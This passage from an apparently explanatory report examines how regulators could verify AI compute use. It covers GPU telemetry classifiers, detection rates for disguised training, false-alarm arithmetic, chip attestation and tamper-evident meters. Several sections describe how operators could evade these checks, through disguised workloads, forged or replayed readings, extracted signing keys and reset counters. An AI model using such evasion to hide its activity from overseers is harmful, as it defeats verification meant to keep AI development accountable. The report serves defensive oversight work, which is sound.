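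Energy also probably does not rise in proportion to operations. The assumption is most reasonable for prefill, which uses the chip much as training's forward pass does. Decode uses a lot of energy to move data. In *Seeing is Free*, generating a token took about ten times as long as processing one from the prompt, at similar power, and so used about ten times the energy. That is more than three times the energy the argument would predict for training on a token. These were small GPUs, and a server generating many replies at once would probably use much less energy per token. But the ratio of training energy to inference energy is clearly not always three. With LoRA, even the ratio of operations is closer to two.

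Hidden training must still use energy and chip time, which helps a verifier who already knows how much the declared work should use. If an operator declared a known amount of prefill on a known model but secretly trained on 10% of the tokens, total energy use would rise by 20%. Training on 2.5% would raise it by only 5%, which is about the error that Yang and colleagues found in uncalibrated power readings.

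That smaller amount of training would still use about 7% of the total energy. At the site with 20,000 H100s described earlier, 4% of a year's chip-hours was enough for a run of 10^25 operations. Kimpson and colleagues also consider energy only a weak limit on what a determined operator could compute.

To separate training from inference, Rahman and Tajdari's deployed classifier uses the shape and rhythm of the readings and ignores the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed. This makes it harder for an operator to fool the classifier by imitating another chip's normal readings. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that energy may become more important as operators learn to disguise other signs of training, but they call this speculative.

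### What an operator could declare

The least intrusive declaration is a workload class, for example that a group of chips does only inference. The verifier then looks for signs of training, which suits a rule that bans training on those chips. If the rule allows fine-tuning or small training runs, the verifier must also determine the size of each run. The operator of Beam's text-generating chips could truthfully declare inference, unless the rule defined the class by the purpose of the work.

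An operator could instead declare a list of permitted workloads, such as prefill, decode and idling for a particular model. Running anything else would violate the declaration, whether or not it was training. Kimpson points out that hidden training would then have to look like one of the declared workloads, which is harder than just not looking like training. The verifier could compare the observed workload with recordings of the declared ones.

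The list of recorded workloads has to be complete. When Kimpson left prefill out of the recordings, the detector flagged all prefill, although it was legitimate inference. A company serving many models would need a long list, and Kimpson did not test how the effort of recording everything would grow with the number of models. An alarm would show only that the chips had done something undeclared, which might be a harmless scientific calculation.

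The most detailed option is to declare the exact job, including the model, code, data and number of tokens. The verifier would then have the two figures missing from the energy argument, and could rerun part of the work to check its result and the resources it used. If the declaration also recorded where the output went, the verifier could link generated text to the model later trained on it. However, the operator would have to reveal much of what metering is supposed to keep private.

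A regulator could limit that intrusion by asking for exact jobs only when an operator trains a large model and accepting a list for everything else. Text generated to train a future model would then appear on the list as ordinary inference.

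## Recognising training from a chip's own telemetry

Even the least detailed declaration, that a group of chips does only inference, is hard to check by looking at raw readings. A verifier would need a classifier, a program that assigns each recording to a workload class. Researchers build one by running jobs of known class, recording the telemetry, and having the program learn which patterns go with which class. They then test it on recordings that were not used to build it.

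### Sorting jobs on a university supercomputer

Data-centre managers had a use for such classifiers before regulators did, because knowing what a job is makes it easier to schedule. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) published labelled recordings of 3,430 jobs from a cluster with 448 Nvidia V100 GPUs and invited other researchers to beat its results. The recordings contained seven GPU readings, including utilisation, memory use, temperature and power, taken about nine times a second. A classifier had to identify which of 26 neural-network designs a job was using from 60 seconds of these readings.

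The best program was right on 93.02% of excerpts from the middle of a job. No program did better than about 83% on the first 60 seconds, possibly because jobs look alike while they load and prepare their data. The best program used only 28 numbers per excerpt, which described how much each reading varied and how the readings varied together.

All the labelled jobs were training runs, so the experiment did not test whether telemetry can separate training from inference. Nor did it test whether telemetry can separate AI from other computing, although Rahman and Tajdari cite it as evidence for this. It did show that a few coarse readings contain enough information to distinguish training runs from one another.

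The 93% may also overstate how well the classifier would do on new jobs. Many jobs used several GPUs, so the 3,430 jobs produced more than 17,000 recordings. Tang and colleagues used 80% of the recordings for fitting and 20% for testing, but do not mention keeping all the recordings from one job on the same side of the split. If a classifier is fitted on one GPU's recording and tested on another's from the same job, the test is easier than one on a job it has never seen.

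### 1,404 runs on nine GPU models

Rahman and Tajdari addressed the regulator's version of the problem in June 2026, asking whether a given GPU is training a model. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants states to restrict AI training. MIRI's *Summary* of its 2026 conference papers presents the study as work towards verifying such restrictions, so the institute has a stake in the answer. The workload code is public, so other researchers can repeat the tests.

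The data came from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Six were data-centre models, from the A100 of 2020 to the recent B200, and three were consumer models, including a laptop chip. Once a second, the researchers recorded the nine NVML signals listed earlier.

| Work | Runs | What it included |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 446 | Image and language models, LoRA fine-tuning, and training split over several GPUs, with models of up to 70 billion parameters |
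| Disguised training | 421 | 20 families of evasion strategy |
| Inference | 352 | Mostly language models, of up to 671 billion parameters; also image recognition, speech and image generation |
| Other computing | 185 | Scientific calculations, cryptocurrency mining, video processing and idle GPUs |

The runs were short. Together they took about 117 GPU-hours, an average of five GPU-minutes each, whereas a large training run lasts for weeks. They were also repetitive, because the 1,404 runs covered only about 150 distinct workloads. (The paper's own counts range from 149 to 162.)

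### From readings to a verdict

The classifier does not look at a whole run at once. Rahman and Tajdari cut each recording into overlapping windows, most often 30 seconds long, with a new one starting every 15 seconds. A 30-second window holds 30 readings of each signal, or 270 numbers. Software reduces these to 166 features:

- 117 are basic statistics, 13 for each signal, such as its average, its maximum and how widely it varied.
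- 15 measure autocorrelation, which is how closely a signal resembles itself a few seconds earlier. They cover utilisation, power and memory at delays of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 readings.
- The other 34 include the ratio of power to utilisation, the share of time the chip sat idle, and how quickly memory use levelled off at the start.

One reading a second is too slow to follow a training cycle that lasts about a second, so the features must instead capture slower rhythms, the spread of the readings and how the signals vary together.

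A random forest of 400 decision trees then classifies the window. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether power varied by more than a certain amount, and learns from a different random sample of the data. The forest combines the trees' outputs into a probability that the GPU is training. XGBoost, another method that combines many trees, was almost as accurate (98.14% against the forest's 98.21%). Logistic regression, which only adds up weighted features, was 89.8% accurate, so combinations of features evidently matter.

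For the main test, Rahman and Tajdari divided the runs into five groups, fitted the forest to four of them, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every group. They kept all the windows from one run in the same group, which avoids the weakness in the MIT data. Eight runs were too short to use, leaving 1,396 runs and 26,496 windows.

### 98.2%, and what it measures

The forest classified 98.2% of windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of the training windows (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others (its false-positive rate). Always guessing "training" would have been right for about 62% of the runs, the share that were training. Shorter windows made little difference, with accuracy still at 98.15% on five seconds of data.

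These figures appear to come from a single forest that used all 166 features. Rahman and Tajdari do not give a separate accuracy for the two-stage version described earlier, which they recommend for deployment.

The classifier also worked on GPU models it had never seen. The researchers tested it on each of nine models after fitting it to the other eight, and it was 100% accurate on all but the B200, where accuracy was above 99%. When they fitted it to only one model, accuracy stayed above 90% from one data-centre model to another but often fell below 50% if the classifier had learned from a consumer chip. A regulator could avoid this by collecting recordings from a range of hardware.

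Classifiers seem to have more trouble with unfamiliar workloads than with unfamiliar chips. When the researchers held out a whole ordinary workload instead of a GPU model, average accuracy was 97.6%. On the laptop chip, a classifier trained on that chip scored 95.1% on unfamiliar workloads, while one trained on the other eight GPU models scored 100%. This is probably because many workloads ran on several GPU models, so a classifier tested on a new chip had often been trained on the same program running on another. In a commercial data centre, it would have to classify new programs all the time.

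The 1,396 runs behind the 98.2% figure included disguised training, although the paper introduces the result as a non-adversarial baseline. The runs were split at random, so the forest had usually learned from other runs that used the same disguise, and the figure therefore doesn't measure resistance to cheating. In their later study of current probes, Gargiulo and Kulp describe 98.2% as the average accuracy against 20 families of strategies that the classifier had not seen, but the correct figure for that test is 92.2%.

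### Disguised training

To measure the classifier's resistance to cheating, Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds in which they devised new ways to disguise training, tried them against the existing classifier, and then refitted it with the new examples. The refitted classifier detected every strategy included in its fitting data. In a harder test, they left one family of strategies out of the fitting data and measured how often the classifier detected it.

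| General type of disguise | Detection by a classifier fitted only to ordinary work | Detection after fitting to other disguises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altered utilisation | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| Reduced memory use, or imitation of other work | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| Training presented as inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| Combined methods on one GPU | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Training spread over several GPUs | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
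| Strategies informed by the classifier itself | Not tested | 43–87% |

A regulator could not simply train a classifier on undisguised workloads and leave it running, because some disguises evaded it nearly every time, as the first column of figures shows. Training it on other disguises improved detection a great deal, including for strategies that were not in its training data.

Average detection was 95.2% across the 18 families whose designers had no inside knowledge of the classifier, and 92.2% once the two that exploited such knowledge were included. Both averages weight each family equally, but an operator would not choose a strategy at random. Average detection was below 90% for five of the 20 families. Three of those five required no knowledge of the classifier, and the classifier caught one of the three only 59% of the time.

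Knowing the classifier helped evasion the most. Before refitting, the informed strategies evaded the previous version up to 94% of the time. After refitting, average detection was 87% for the informed family that used full fine-tuning and 43% for the one that used LoRA. Rahman and Tajdari compare this round to a developer stealing the regulator's classifier. They also released their own classifier and invited others to attack it, which helps find weaknesses but gives every operator the same knowledge. A regulator would probably have to keep its working version secret and refit it regularly with its own data.

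A real operator might hide training more successfully than these results suggest. Rahman and Tajdari designed both the attacks and the defence, so when they left a strategy out of the fitting data, similar strategies often remained. All the disguises used PyTorch, a standard AI programming framework, and the researchers did not test custom low-level GPU code. However, disguises can slow the operator's work. Rahman and Tajdari expect the slowdown to be prohibitive for frontier training, but they do not report how large it was for each strategy.

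Some disguises also raised power use elsewhere in the machine. For 49 workloads on a desktop computer, the researchers compared NVML's power readings with those from a smart plug at the wall. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the rest of the computer drew an average of 68 to 80 watts. Under four of the strategies it drew 180 to 230 watts, because they kept the main processor busy. A meter outside the machine records this extra power, which NVML does not capture.

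### Eight GPUs and eight thousand

The multi-GPU results are the most encouraging, because training a frontier model takes many chips. The classifier detected each of the four multi-GPU families at least 99.6% of the time. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this partly to heavy data traffic between GPUs over NVLink. None of the nine signals measures that traffic, so the classifier presumably recognised its side effects, such as short pauses in the arithmetic.

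But the largest machine in the study had eight GPUs in one server. In a large cluster, chips also communicate between servers over slower connections, and failures and delays interrupt the regular pattern of work. Rahman and Tajdari think training at that scale will remain distinctive because it needs so much communication. That is plausible for pretraining, where every chip takes part in the updates, but less so for reinforcement learning, which they don't list among their categories of training. During reinforcement learning, most of the chips may only be generating text, as they were for Beam.

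The inference data also leave out serving many users at once, which is what a company's inference chips mostly do. The study did not cover data processing or predictive analytics either. The false-positive rate of 3.06% is therefore an average over the experiment's mix of work, and the rate at a commercial site could be higher or lower.

All of the results also assume that the readings are genuine, but an operator who controls the software could forge them or replay old ones.

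### Finer counters for a different question

More detailed readings do not automatically make a better detector of training. WAVE (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), the very slow monitoring system mentioned earlier, uses the profiling tool Nsight Compute to read performance counters for each small program that runs on the GPU. Rahman and Tajdari give WAVE's accuracy as 87% to 93%.

WAVE checks the size of a model during inference, so its weaker result is not directly comparable with 98.2% at no measurable slowdown. A cloud customer who pays for a large model might want to know that the provider has not substituted a smaller one, and a regulator might want to know that a model does not exceed a permitted size. The published code, sept-usc's *Wave*, searches for a model that would violate the claimed size limit and still be consistent with the counters. If it finds none, the claim stands. In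 one test, the claimed minimum is 75% of the model's true size, so the search should find nothing. In another, the claimed minimum is 125% of the true size, so the search should find a model below that minimum that is consistent with the counters.

The two accuracy figures therefore measure different tasks on different workloads, with different kinds of error. WAVE was not tested on training, and the telemetry classifier does not estimate model size, so neither result shows how well the other system would perform its task.

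The difference in overhead matters more for how a verifier could use the two methods. NVML readings add little enough overhead to be collected from every chip all the time. WAVE takes 13 to 54 times the normal running time, so it is suitable only for brief checks, for example on a GPU whose operator says it is serving a particular model. The code's tests need only two generated tokens, so such a check could be short.

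### One flag in four

A false-positive rate of 3.06% would produce many false alarms, because a verifier would apply the classifier to a large number of honest chips. Suppose a site has 10,000 GPUs, of which 100 are doing undeclared training and 9,900 are doing what the operator declared. With a recall of 98.9%, the classifier flags 99 of the 100. It also flags 3.06% of the 9,900, or about 303. Only about one in four of the 402 flags is correct.

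In the experiment, 97.4% of the windows that the classifier flagged were training. The classifier is the same at the imaginary site, but the base rate, the share of chips that are training, is much lower. About 62% of runs in the experiment were training, compared with 1% of chips at the site. If nobody at the site were training, the classifier would still flag about 306 GPUs.

The general formula, for a base rate *b*, a recall *r* and a false-positive rate *f*, is

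share of flags that are right = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The false-positive rate would have to fall to 1% for half the flags at this site to be right, and to about 0.11% for nine in ten. A verifier can lower the rate by requiring a higher probability for a flag, but the classifier will then miss more training. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator looking for covert training would want to catch as much of it as possible, while a cloud company would rather avoid accusing its customers.

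If the operator disguised training with the family of strategies that is hardest to detect, where the detection rate is 43%, the share of correct flags would fall to 43 out of about 346, or one in eight.

Flags would also be more reliable than in this example in the case regulators care about most, a large training run. As calculated earlier, completing 10^25 operations within a year would take about 800 H100s. If 800 of the 10,000 GPUs were training, the classifier would flag 791 of them and about 282 others, so nearly three in four flags would be correct. The chips in a large run must also exchange data, so hundreds of flags would appear on machines with fast connections to each other, which an inspector would notice.

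### Looking again

The 3.06% applies to a single 30-second window, and a verifier can watch for much longer. A simple rule is to raise an alarm only if the classifier flags three of five consecutive windows. Kimpson uses this rule, with shorter windows, for a monitor based on a current probe, and counts false alarms per hour of monitoring instead of per window.

How much this helps depends on whether the classifier's errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one window does not make a mistake in the next more likely. The table shows the rule applied to the site with 100 undeclared training GPUs, using non-overlapping 30-second windows.

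| Rule | Correct flags, out of 100 | False flags, out of 9,900 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One window | 99 | 303 |
| Three of five windows, independent errors | 100 | 3 |
| Three of five windows, same GPUs wrong every time | 99 | 303 |

Two and a half minutes of observation would almost solve the problem if errors were independent, but if they always fell on the same GPUs, the verifier would learn nothing new by watching longer.

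Real errors probably lie in between, but they are likely to repeat because a GPU running the same program for hours produces similar readings throughout. If the program resembles training in one window, it will probably resemble training in the next. The same program may also be running on hundreds of GPUs, so one misclassified inference job could trigger false alarms across much of the site. Rahman and Tajdari do not break down their false positives by workload, so their results do not show how many came from a few programs.

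The classifier can also miss the same training run repeatedly. If it recognised the hardest disguise in a random 43% of windows, a verifier that kept watching would eventually catch nearly every run. But if it recognised 43% of runs and missed the others in every window, watching longer would not help. In the random case, the three-of-five rule would slightly lower detection, to about 36% of GPUs in each set of five windows, because it requires a majority and the classifier recognises training in fewer than half of windows on average.

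Even independent errors add up over time. A day contains 576 separate sets of five windows, and three false alarms in each would mean more than 1,500 a day across the site. A verifier would do better to judge each GPU on a whole day's readings, or several days'. For a run that needs 800 GPUs for a year, a few days is a short wait. In a simulation of data-centre power by Kimpson and colleagues, the best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but over a full day their method caught at least 87% of such runs, with false alarms in 0.1% of honest ones.

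When errors persist, the verifier needs a different kind of evidence. It could ask the operator which job was running on the flagged GPUs, rerun part of it, and, if the job turned out to be as declared, add the readings to the data used to fit the classifier. The next version of the classifier would then recognise that program wherever it ran. This could greatly reduce false alarms at a site with a stable set of workloads, though an operator might try to get a disguised training job accepted as a correctly declared one.

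### A public baseline

Much of this uncertainty comes from a lack of data. Leading AI companies have recordings from thousands of chips but little reason to publish them with labels. Independent researchers can label their own runs but can rarely afford more than a few GPUs. Under a 2026 proposal, publicly funded computing centres would fill this gap by publishing their telemetry with a description of what each job was doing.

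The suggested starting point is Alps, a Swiss supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200s. Researchers there developed Apertus, a language model whose weights and training data are public, so telemetry from the project would reveal few secrets. Centres in other countries could join later and add measurements from power meters and network equipment. The eventual aim is an international body that sets common standards for measuring AI workloads, a bit like the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, which does this for physical units.

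The proposal is modelled on independent monitoring of satellite navigation. After Europe's Galileo system failed for about a week in July 2019, volunteers built a network of receivers to monitor the satellites in roughly two months. This was possible because the satellites broadcast their signals to everyone and the EU publishes the format. But GPU telemetry stays inside the data centre, and many operators may not store it, so the scheme would depend on each centre's willingness to take part.

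A shared archive could supply training across many servers, jobs that last for weeks, and enough ordinary work to show whether false positives cluster in particular programs, all of which the 2026 experiments lacked. Researchers could also compare classifiers on the same recordings, as the MIT challenge let them do for neural-network designs. The archive would be less useful for commercial inference, since a research centre does not usually run a chatbot for millions of people. The GH200 is also an awkward reference chip because of the power-reading problems described earlier.

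By the proposal's own account, voluntary publication would mostly expose operators nobody is worried about. A company might also join to look cooperative, then argue that stricter verification is unnecessary. The archive would provide honest examples for building classifiers. Public centres have little reason to falsify these examples, though an operator hiding a training run would have a strong reason to do so.

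## When a reading from the operator's own hardware can be believed

An operator who controls a server's software can falsify any telemetry that passes through that software. The operator could train a model while sending readings from a chatbot to the regulator, and even a perfect classifier would then label the workload as inference.

The usual technical remedy is attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about itself so that others can detect any later change to the statement.

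### How a chip signs a reading

Attestation relies on a private key, which stays in the chip and produces signatures, and a public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. In the version that O'Gara and colleagues describe for compute accounting, the chip generates both keys itself, ideally in a dedicated security module, and the verifier receives the public key before the first measurement. A reading could then go through these steps:

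1. The verifier sends the chip a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip takes a measurement, for example a count of 3.4 × 10^19 operations over the past day, which is what an H100 would do at 40% of its 16-bit peak.
3. The chip puts the count, the nonce and its own identity into one message and signs it with the private key.
4. The operator passes the signed message to the verifier.
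5. The verifier checks the signature with the public key, makes sure the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the count with the operator's declaration.

If the operator changes one digit of the count in transit, the signature no longer matches the message. A genuine reading resent from a quiet day last month would have a valid signature but the wrong nonce. However, a signature protects a message only from the moment of signing, so a chip that received a false count would sign it.

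### What Nvidia's chips sign today

The H100 can already do most of this, though not with operation counts. Nvidia says in a technical post that it burns a different private key into the fuses of each H100. It keeps the matching public key and issues a certificate for it, a signed document confirming that the key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip. A verifier checks this certificate and asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked it.

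In this kind of attestation, a "measurement" is usually a hash of the chip's software or settings instead of a physical quantity. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* gives examples for one of the company's network cards, including the firmware's version number, a hash of the firmware and a hash of its configuration. To verify a GPU, Nvidia's online service compares the signed hashes with reference values that Nvidia also publishes, as Intel explains in its own documentation. A matching hash shows that the GPU is running the expected version, but an outsider may not know what that version does. One developer who had worked through the whole procedure still had to ask on Nvidia's forum, in a post called *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*

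Harmless changes can also break the match. An advisory from Nvidia describes a repair that permanently switches off a faulty part of a GPU's memory, which alters the measurements. Older versions of the driver, the software a server uses to control its GPUs, did not recognise the repair as legitimate, so an honest owner's GPU could fail attestation. A regulator would need a way to resolve such cases without treating each one as a violation.

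Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists everything in the result a verifier receives. Version 3.0 has 31 detailed entries, most of them about certificates, signatures and reference values. Others identify the GPU model and the individual chip, give the driver and firmware versions, and show whether debugging features are on. An optional entry lists the GPU's connections to NVSwitches, the chips that link GPUs to one another. This list might help a verifier work out which GPUs belong to the same cluster.

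None of the entries gives an operation count, a utilisation figure, a power reading or a workload class. An H100 that spent the night training a model would produce the same result as one that sat idle. But if Nvidia added a regulatory meter to its firmware, the existing hashes could show that a chip was running the version with the meter, and a new entry could carry the count.

### Confidential computing switches off the counters

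Nvidia offers GPU attestation as part of confidential computing, which lets a customer process data on someone else's machine without giving the owner access to the data. The customer's work runs in a trusted execution environment that covers part of the server's CPU and one or more GPUs. This environment looks like a natural place for a meter, since confidential computing already assumes the machine's owner may be hostile.

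An H100 in full confidential mode has no readable performance counters. Nvidia disables them because someone could use them to infer what a customer's program is doing (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). According to an article in ACM Queue, the hardware enforces this. Pedersen and colleagues' counting method relies on the tensor-core counter, so it would presumably not work in this mode.

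Programmers who need the counters can use a separate mode called CC-DevTools. Nvidia's descriptions of it differ. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that encryption stays on, while the company's technical post describes the security protections as disabled. Nvidia warns in its release notes that a GPU in this mode will fail attestation, so a verifier cannot get readable counters and a passing attestation from the same GPU at the same time.

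The coarser NVML readings do not fill the gap. NVML still works in confidential mode, because the customer's software uses it to fetch the attestation report. But the report contains none of the nine signals that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier needs, so the customer's software could alter those signals before passing them on. Nvidia also lets technicians see only basic information about the GPU's health through the server's management controller, a small separate computer for maintaining the machine.

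Adding a meter to the confidential mode would not necessarily defeat the purpose of hiding the counters, because one signed total a day would reveal much less about a program than readings every 100 milliseconds. Nvidia would have to build the meter, though. A firmware update might be enough if the chip's firmware can still read the counters in this mode; otherwise, the meter would require a new chip. The network-card version of a guarantee processor has a similar problem because, as Petrie and Aarne note, confidential computing currently stops other companies' devices from reading the GPU's memory directly.

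A verifier could also do without counters. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. The verifier could then calculate the number of model operations from the model's size and the amount of data. A limited version already exists as open-source software. The UK's AI Security Institute has also tested confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, in which it ran safety evaluations without exposing confidential information.

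This approach would be harder to use for frontier training. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe confidential environments with at most eight GPUs, so a run on 10,000 GPUs would need 1,250 environments and a reliable way to connect their certificates. In Nvidia's early software for the H100, encryption also limited traffic between the main processor and the GPU to about 4 gigabytes a second. Blackwell chips can avoid much of this slowdown when paired with a compatible processor.

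The machine's owner also decides whether to use confidential mode, since the host system turns it on and off. A rule that relied on this mode would have to require operators to leave it on, and would have to treat an unexplained failure to produce a valid report as a possible violation.

### From a signed reading to a true declaration

Suppose that Nvidia solved these problems and every chip could sign its own operation count. An operator declares a total for a site, and the signed counts add up to the same number. The declaration is then true if:

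1. the counter measures what the verifier thinks it measures;
2. its value reaches the signing circuit unchanged;
3. only the chip holds the private key;
4. the reading is fresh and covers the whole period;
5. every chip reports;
6. the firmware and the company that made the chip are honest.

An accurate counter can still omit information the verifier needs. The tensor-core counter, for example, does not record the number format. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that components built for one purpose may not withstand attackers who have a strong reason to defeat them. The best response is to test the counter. A verifier could run matrix multiplications of known size on randomly chosen chips and compare the expected operation counts with the readings, much as Pedersen and colleagues did on an H100. This would catch an inaccurate counter, but might miss one designed to be accurate only during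 tests.

The operator's software might be able to change the number after the counter records it and before it is signed. Rahman and Tajdari therefore treat a protected path from the counter to the monitoring program as a minimum requirement. The signing circuit could read the counter directly, or the number could pass through firmware protected by secure boot, the start-up check that allows only signed firmware to run. Rollback protection stops the operator from loading an older signed version with a known flaw. If a classifier runs at the operator's site, the verifier has to check it too, because the operator could replace it with one that labels everything as inference.

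If the operator had the private key, it could sign any number it liked, which would be worse than a faulty meter. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) note in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that published attacks, some of them physical, have broken trusted execution environments. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, Nvidia's position is that confidential computing protects against basic physical attacks, such as listening devices on the connections between chips, but that "sophisticated physical attacks" are out of scope. That limit is reasonable for a hospital renting GPUs in a guarded data centre, where few attackers can get near the machines, but it is much less reassuring to a regulator when the company under suspicion owns the data centre.

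The best defense against key theft is to make it expensive at scale. Each chip has its own key, so an operator who extracted one could forge only that chip's readings. To hide a run of 10^25 operations over a year, the operator would have to extract the keys of about 800 H100s. A secure enclosure around each chip would make extraction more expensive and more likely to leave traces. Nvidia can also revoke a chip's certificate if it knows the key has been stolen.

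A nonce proves that a signature is new, but the signed count might cover only part of the day. Monfared and colleagues note that a user with full control of the server can reset today's counters. A regulatory meter would need a total that can only rise and survives a loss of power. If the total was 5.000 × 10^21 on Monday and 5.034 × 10^21 on Tuesday, the chip did 3.4 × 10^19 operations in between, however many times it restarted. A total lower than the previous one would show that something was wrong.

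Attestation covers only the chips in the verifier's inventory, and an operator might report some of those and omit others. Each report includes the chip's unique identity, so a verifier can tell which chips are missing. Some will be missing because they failed, which is common in large clusters, so inspectors would have to examine a sample of the chips that the operator says are broken. Baker and colleagues add that secure boot might be able to make a chip record every job, which would prevent an operator from leaving out jobs it wants to hide.

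The maker's honesty is the hardest of the six to check from outside. Nvidia designs the chip, writes its firmware, issues its certificates and publishes the reference values. An American regulator checking an American company might accept that, but a Chinese verifier checking an American data centre probably would not. An American verifier would probably have the same objection to Huawei's chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties could transfer the right to approve firmware from the chip maker to the verifier. Petrie and Aarne propose an open-source guarantee processor that outsiders can audit even if the rest of the chip stays secret. Publishing a design does not prove that the factory followed it, so verifiers would also have to scan some finished chips and compare them with it. Baker and colleagues list that comparison as an open research problem. An open design would also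 help with the owners' worries about back doors.

Even if everyone involved is honest, the security features may have flaws. Baker and colleagues describe the record of such features as mixed at best, citing an Intel report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in the confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies of Intel and AMD, the two main makers of server processors. By contrast, iPhones have become more secure. People often bypassed their secure boot in the early to mid 2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones that have gone years without an update. Chip makers could probably make similar progress with accelerators, but slowly. They can fix some firmware flaws remotely, but they usually can't fix a hardware flaw after manufacture, so they might have to replace millions of chips.

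Baker and colleagues also see a commercial obstacle. When the same chip does the work and checks it, stronger security can delay the whole product or make it slower, and customers mostly pay for speed. Several of the experts they interviewed wanted a separate circuit used only for security, which leading AI chips lack. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current and next-generation chips will be robust enough, although they allow that the existing ones might be adequate. A separate device from a different maker would avoid some of these trade-offs.

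### Tamper-proof or tamper-evident

The security a meter needs depends on whether it must stop an attack or only reveal one. O'Gara and colleagues call hardware tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the skill and money to alter it, and tamper-resistant if only some attackers do. Tamper-evident hardware may not stop an attack, but it lets an inspector detect one quickly and cheaply. Tamper-respondent hardware reacts to an attack, for example by deleting its keys when someone opens the enclosure.

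Ansari argues that governments should aim for tamper evidence and compares this approach to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The agency cannot make cheating impossible, but a state that cheats risks being caught. Baker and colleagues similarly think that secure boot needs only to be tamper-evident, as long as inspectors check chips at random.

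Random checks work well when an operator has to alter many chips. At a site with 20,000 H100s, an operator hiding a year-long run of 10^25 operations would have to falsify about 800 meters, or 4% of them. Inspectors examining 74 randomly chosen chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 800. If they recognised an altered meter only half the time, they would need to examine about 150 chips for the same chance of detecting one.

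Inspections are much weaker when an operator can break the rules by altering only a few chips. O'Gara and colleagues discuss limits on how many chips can communicate at high speed, and warn that a few compromised devices might be able to connect clusters that the rules keep apart. If only eight of the 20,000 chips were compromised, checking 74 would have about a 3% chance of finding at least one. Rules that limit connections may therefore need stronger protection than a meter does.

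The argument for a higher standard is that some operators won't care about getting caught. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish attackers who want to stay hidden from those who are openly hostile. A government that had decided to leave an agreement could break every seal in its data centres on the same day, and the tamper-evident chips would still work. Petrie and Aarne resolve much of the disagreement by separating two uses. They consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying what chips have done, but a guarantee about what chips will do requires an enclosure that permanently disables the chip before an attacker can get past the controls.

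A meter reports on past activity, so tamper evidence seems the better standard for it. Tamper response also has practical drawbacks. If the enclosures around 20,000 chips each had a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm per year, the operator would lose about 20 working chips a year and might have to interrupt training each time. The sensors also need power, even while the chips are in transit. O'Gara and colleagues describe an enclosure that partly avoids the need for power by deriving a secret key from tiny irregularities in its material. Opening the enclosure changes the irregularities, so the chip can no longer recreate the key, even if the power was off at the time.

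Seals and enclosures reveal only physical tampering. An operator who exploited a software flaw would leave them intact, so Baker and colleagues also want secure boot to reveal digital tampering. The short working life of AI chips helps a little. O'Gara and colleagues assume that accelerators last about three years, which limits the time attackers have to find a flaw in one generation, provided the maker fixes it in the next.

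### Timed challenges

Monfared and colleagues studied what a verifier could learn without trusting either the server or the GPU. The verifier sends the GPU a problem and times the answer. The operator cannot produce the right answer without doing the work, and the hardware limits how fast that work can be done. If a correct answer arrives late, the GPU was probably busy with something else or did not have the data it needed in its own memory. They tried four kinds of problem on two Nvidia GPUs, the H100 and the older and much smaller T4.

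| Test | What the GPU has to do | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hash puzzle | Try many inputs until one gives a hash below a set value | On a T4, answers took longer when a language model was running, and longer still with a larger model |
| Sequential delay | Carry out a long chain of calculations, each of which needs the previous result | On a T4, times were much steadier than for the hash puzzle, and language models changed them noticeably |
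| Matrix multiplication | Solve a similar puzzle by multiplying large matrices on the tensor cores | On an H100, larger language models caused longer delays |
| Memory residency | Compute a hash that depends on scattered parts of a 60-gigabyte block of random data | On an H100, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was outside the GPU's own memory |

The hash puzzle must be run many times because the time to find a solution is random, with a standard deviation as large as the average. The average of 400 puzzles is still uncertain by about 5%, so a verifier would need at least that many to be reasonably sure that a GPU had slowed by 10%. The sequential test is more predictable because every problem has the same number of steps. Neither test uses the tensor cores.

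The matrix test does use the GPU's tensor cores. The matrices are 32,768 numbers wide, and multiplying two of them takes 7 × 10^13 operations, or at least 0.07 seconds on an H100 at its 16-bit peak. The verifier can check the answer without repeating the multiplication, by multiplying both the claimed product and the original matrices by the same random list of numbers and seeing whether the results agree. Monfared and colleagues do this five times, which takes less than a thousandth of the original operations and leaves at most a 1 in 32 chance of accepting a wrong answer.

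For the memory test, the verifier has the GPU store the block of random data, waits for a random time of up to two minutes, and then sends a set of nonces. The GPU has to combine these with the stored data, so it cannot compute the answer in advance. If the operator has moved the block to the server's main memory to make room for something else, the data has to travel over the slower PCIe connection, which delays the answer and lets the verifier detect the move. When Monfared and colleagues ran a model with 72 billion parameters on the H100, the model and the block did not both fit in the GPU's memory, and the answers arrived noticeably later.

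These tests could help a verifier check that a chip is idle. If a supposedly idle H100 keeps solving matrix puzzles at full speed, it has little tensor-core capacity left for secret training. But the puzzles have to run all the time, and 1,000 H100s drawing close to their 700-watt limit would waste about 6 gigawatt-hours a year. Monfared and colleagues found that on chips doing useful work, the hash and sequential tests noticeably slowed language models.

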